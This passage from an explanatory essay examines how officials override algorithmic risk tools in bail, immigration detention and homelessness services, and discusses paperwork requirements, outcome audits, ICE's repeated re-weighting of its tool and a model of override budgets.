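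Requiring more paperwork before an adverse action can offset that fear. Hausman cites research by Mummolo on New York City police, who had to provide more documentation for street stops after a change in procedure. Officers then made fewer stops, and a larger share of their searches found contraband, which suggests that they mostly gave up the stops with the weakest grounds. However, the officers were not overriding a tool, and the higher success rate does not show how much contraband they missed by stopping fewer people.

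A heavier burden will also discourage some good overrides, as required corrections did in the emissions experiment. For example, a judge might decide not to detain someone despite a victim's credible account of threats. A short question on the form about what the official knows that the tool did not use could reduce this problem. A judge could answer in a sentence by citing the victim's statement, but could not cite a criminal record that the tool has already scored.

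Requiring supervisor approval adds to the effort of overriding a result. If supervisors are more willing to reverse releases than detentions, requiring their approval for every override will block more lenient overrides than adverse ones. An agency could instead require approval only when staff reject someone the system passed, or send a sample of both lenient and adverse overrides to reviewers outside the chain of command.

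### Auditing the results

It is easier to check that an official explained an override than to check that the override was right. An audit of outcomes needs to track what happened to people whichever way the decision went. When officials override a pass to impose closer supervision or refuse a loan, an agency could let the tool's pass stand in a small random share of cases and compare the results. Releasing people whom officials proposed to detain would be harder to justify to a future victim, although a court could limit this to minor charges. Without such an experiment, auditors can compare officials who receive similar cases by chance, as Angelova and colleagues did.

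An agency that counts overrides without tracking their outcomes can corrupt its screening tool, because if it treats every override as a fault in the software, it will gradually change the software to match its staff's decisions. Koulish and Calvo report that high rates of disagreement prompted the government to add, delete and re-weight ICE's risk factors to reduce disagreement. ICE went through 19 versions of the tool in about four years. In the 2021 version of their study, Koulish and Calvo conclude that officers' dissent contributed to more punitive scoring rules. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* finds the same sequence in 2017, when officers began dissenting in February and ICE changed the tool in June.

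How often officers disagreed with the tool also varied over time. The share of recommendations they disputed rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached. They also disagreed with low-risk ratings more on Thursdays and less on Fridays. The mix of cases may have varied too, but it seems unlikely that the tool missed so many more relevant facts about people arrested near an election. Audits should therefore track when overrides happen as well as how many there are.

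Telling individual officials how their overrides turned out might help them learn, but each official makes few overrides. The 62 judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues decided about 610 cases each in three and a half years. At the average rates, each would have overridden about 62 passes. Even if it were known how all of those 62 people would have behaved if released, a misconduct rate of 15% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A judge could be much better or worse than the tool, and no one could prove it from the record.

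Pooling all the judges' reasons for overriding would give each judge more useful feedback than a personal success rate, which takes years to accumulate. An audit of the pooled reasons can show that one frequently cited reason, such as a missing telephone number, predicts little and that another deserves more weight.

### A budget of overrides

Agencies could also limit how many overrides each official may make. Virginia already asks pretrial officers to override no more than 15% of recommendations. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models an official who has a fixed number of overrides to use over a series of cases. Each override leaves one fewer for later cases, so the official should override only when the gain is at least as large as the expected value of keeping that override.

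In the simplest version, an official has two cases and one override. Suppose overriding has a 50% chance of helping in each case, and the gain is always 28 points when it helps. Saving the override for the second case is worth 14 points on average, so the official should use it in the first case whenever it would help. Now suppose the gain is 10 points in 40% of cases and 100 points in 10%. The average is still 14, but the official should now pass up a gain of 10 in the first case and save the override for a possible gain of 100 in the second.

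The best rate at which to use overrides therefore depends on how unevenly the gains are spread. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of distributions, multiplying all the gains by the same amount doesn't change this rate. Officials should use their overrides steadily when most exceptions matter about equally, but hold them back when a few matter enormously. Broken legs are exceptions that matter enormously, so officials with an override budget might in principle learn to ignore ordinary oddities and wait for a real exception.

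That depends on the model's strong assumption that the official can see how much each override would gain and that an override never makes things worse. The weaker bail judges could not have met this condition, because they misjudged which facts mattered. An override budget would have reduced the number of their mistakes, but they might have used it on people without telephones. Pokharel and colleagues expect a similar rule to work when officials can see the gain only roughly, but they have not fully worked out that case.

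The data come from homelessness services in St Louis between 2008 and 2014, where caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. There was no tool and no formal budget, so the researchers reconstructed the caseworkers' usual practice from their decisions and counted departures from it. A caseworker who sent a household to a shelter when usual practice favoured transitional housing made something like an adverse override.

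The odds of such a decision were 19% lower after a week in which the number of transitional places that came free was one standard deviation above average. The odds of any departure from usual practice were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Both patterns fit the idea that officials ration their discretion, but Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge other explanations, such as harder cases building up over the weekend. The study did not test whether imposing a budget would improve decisions.

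A strict budget would also treat similar people differently. In the two-case example with uneven gains, a person whose override is worth 10 points gets it if they come second and it is still unused, but not if they come first. Under the same rule for adverse overrides, a judge with detentions left at the end of the month could jail someone they would have released at the start. A judge who had used them all could not detain anyone else, even in a genuine broken-leg case. Requiring a second person to review overrides beyond the limit, instead of forbidding them, would avoid this last problem, provided the reviewer is as willing to question a detention as a release.
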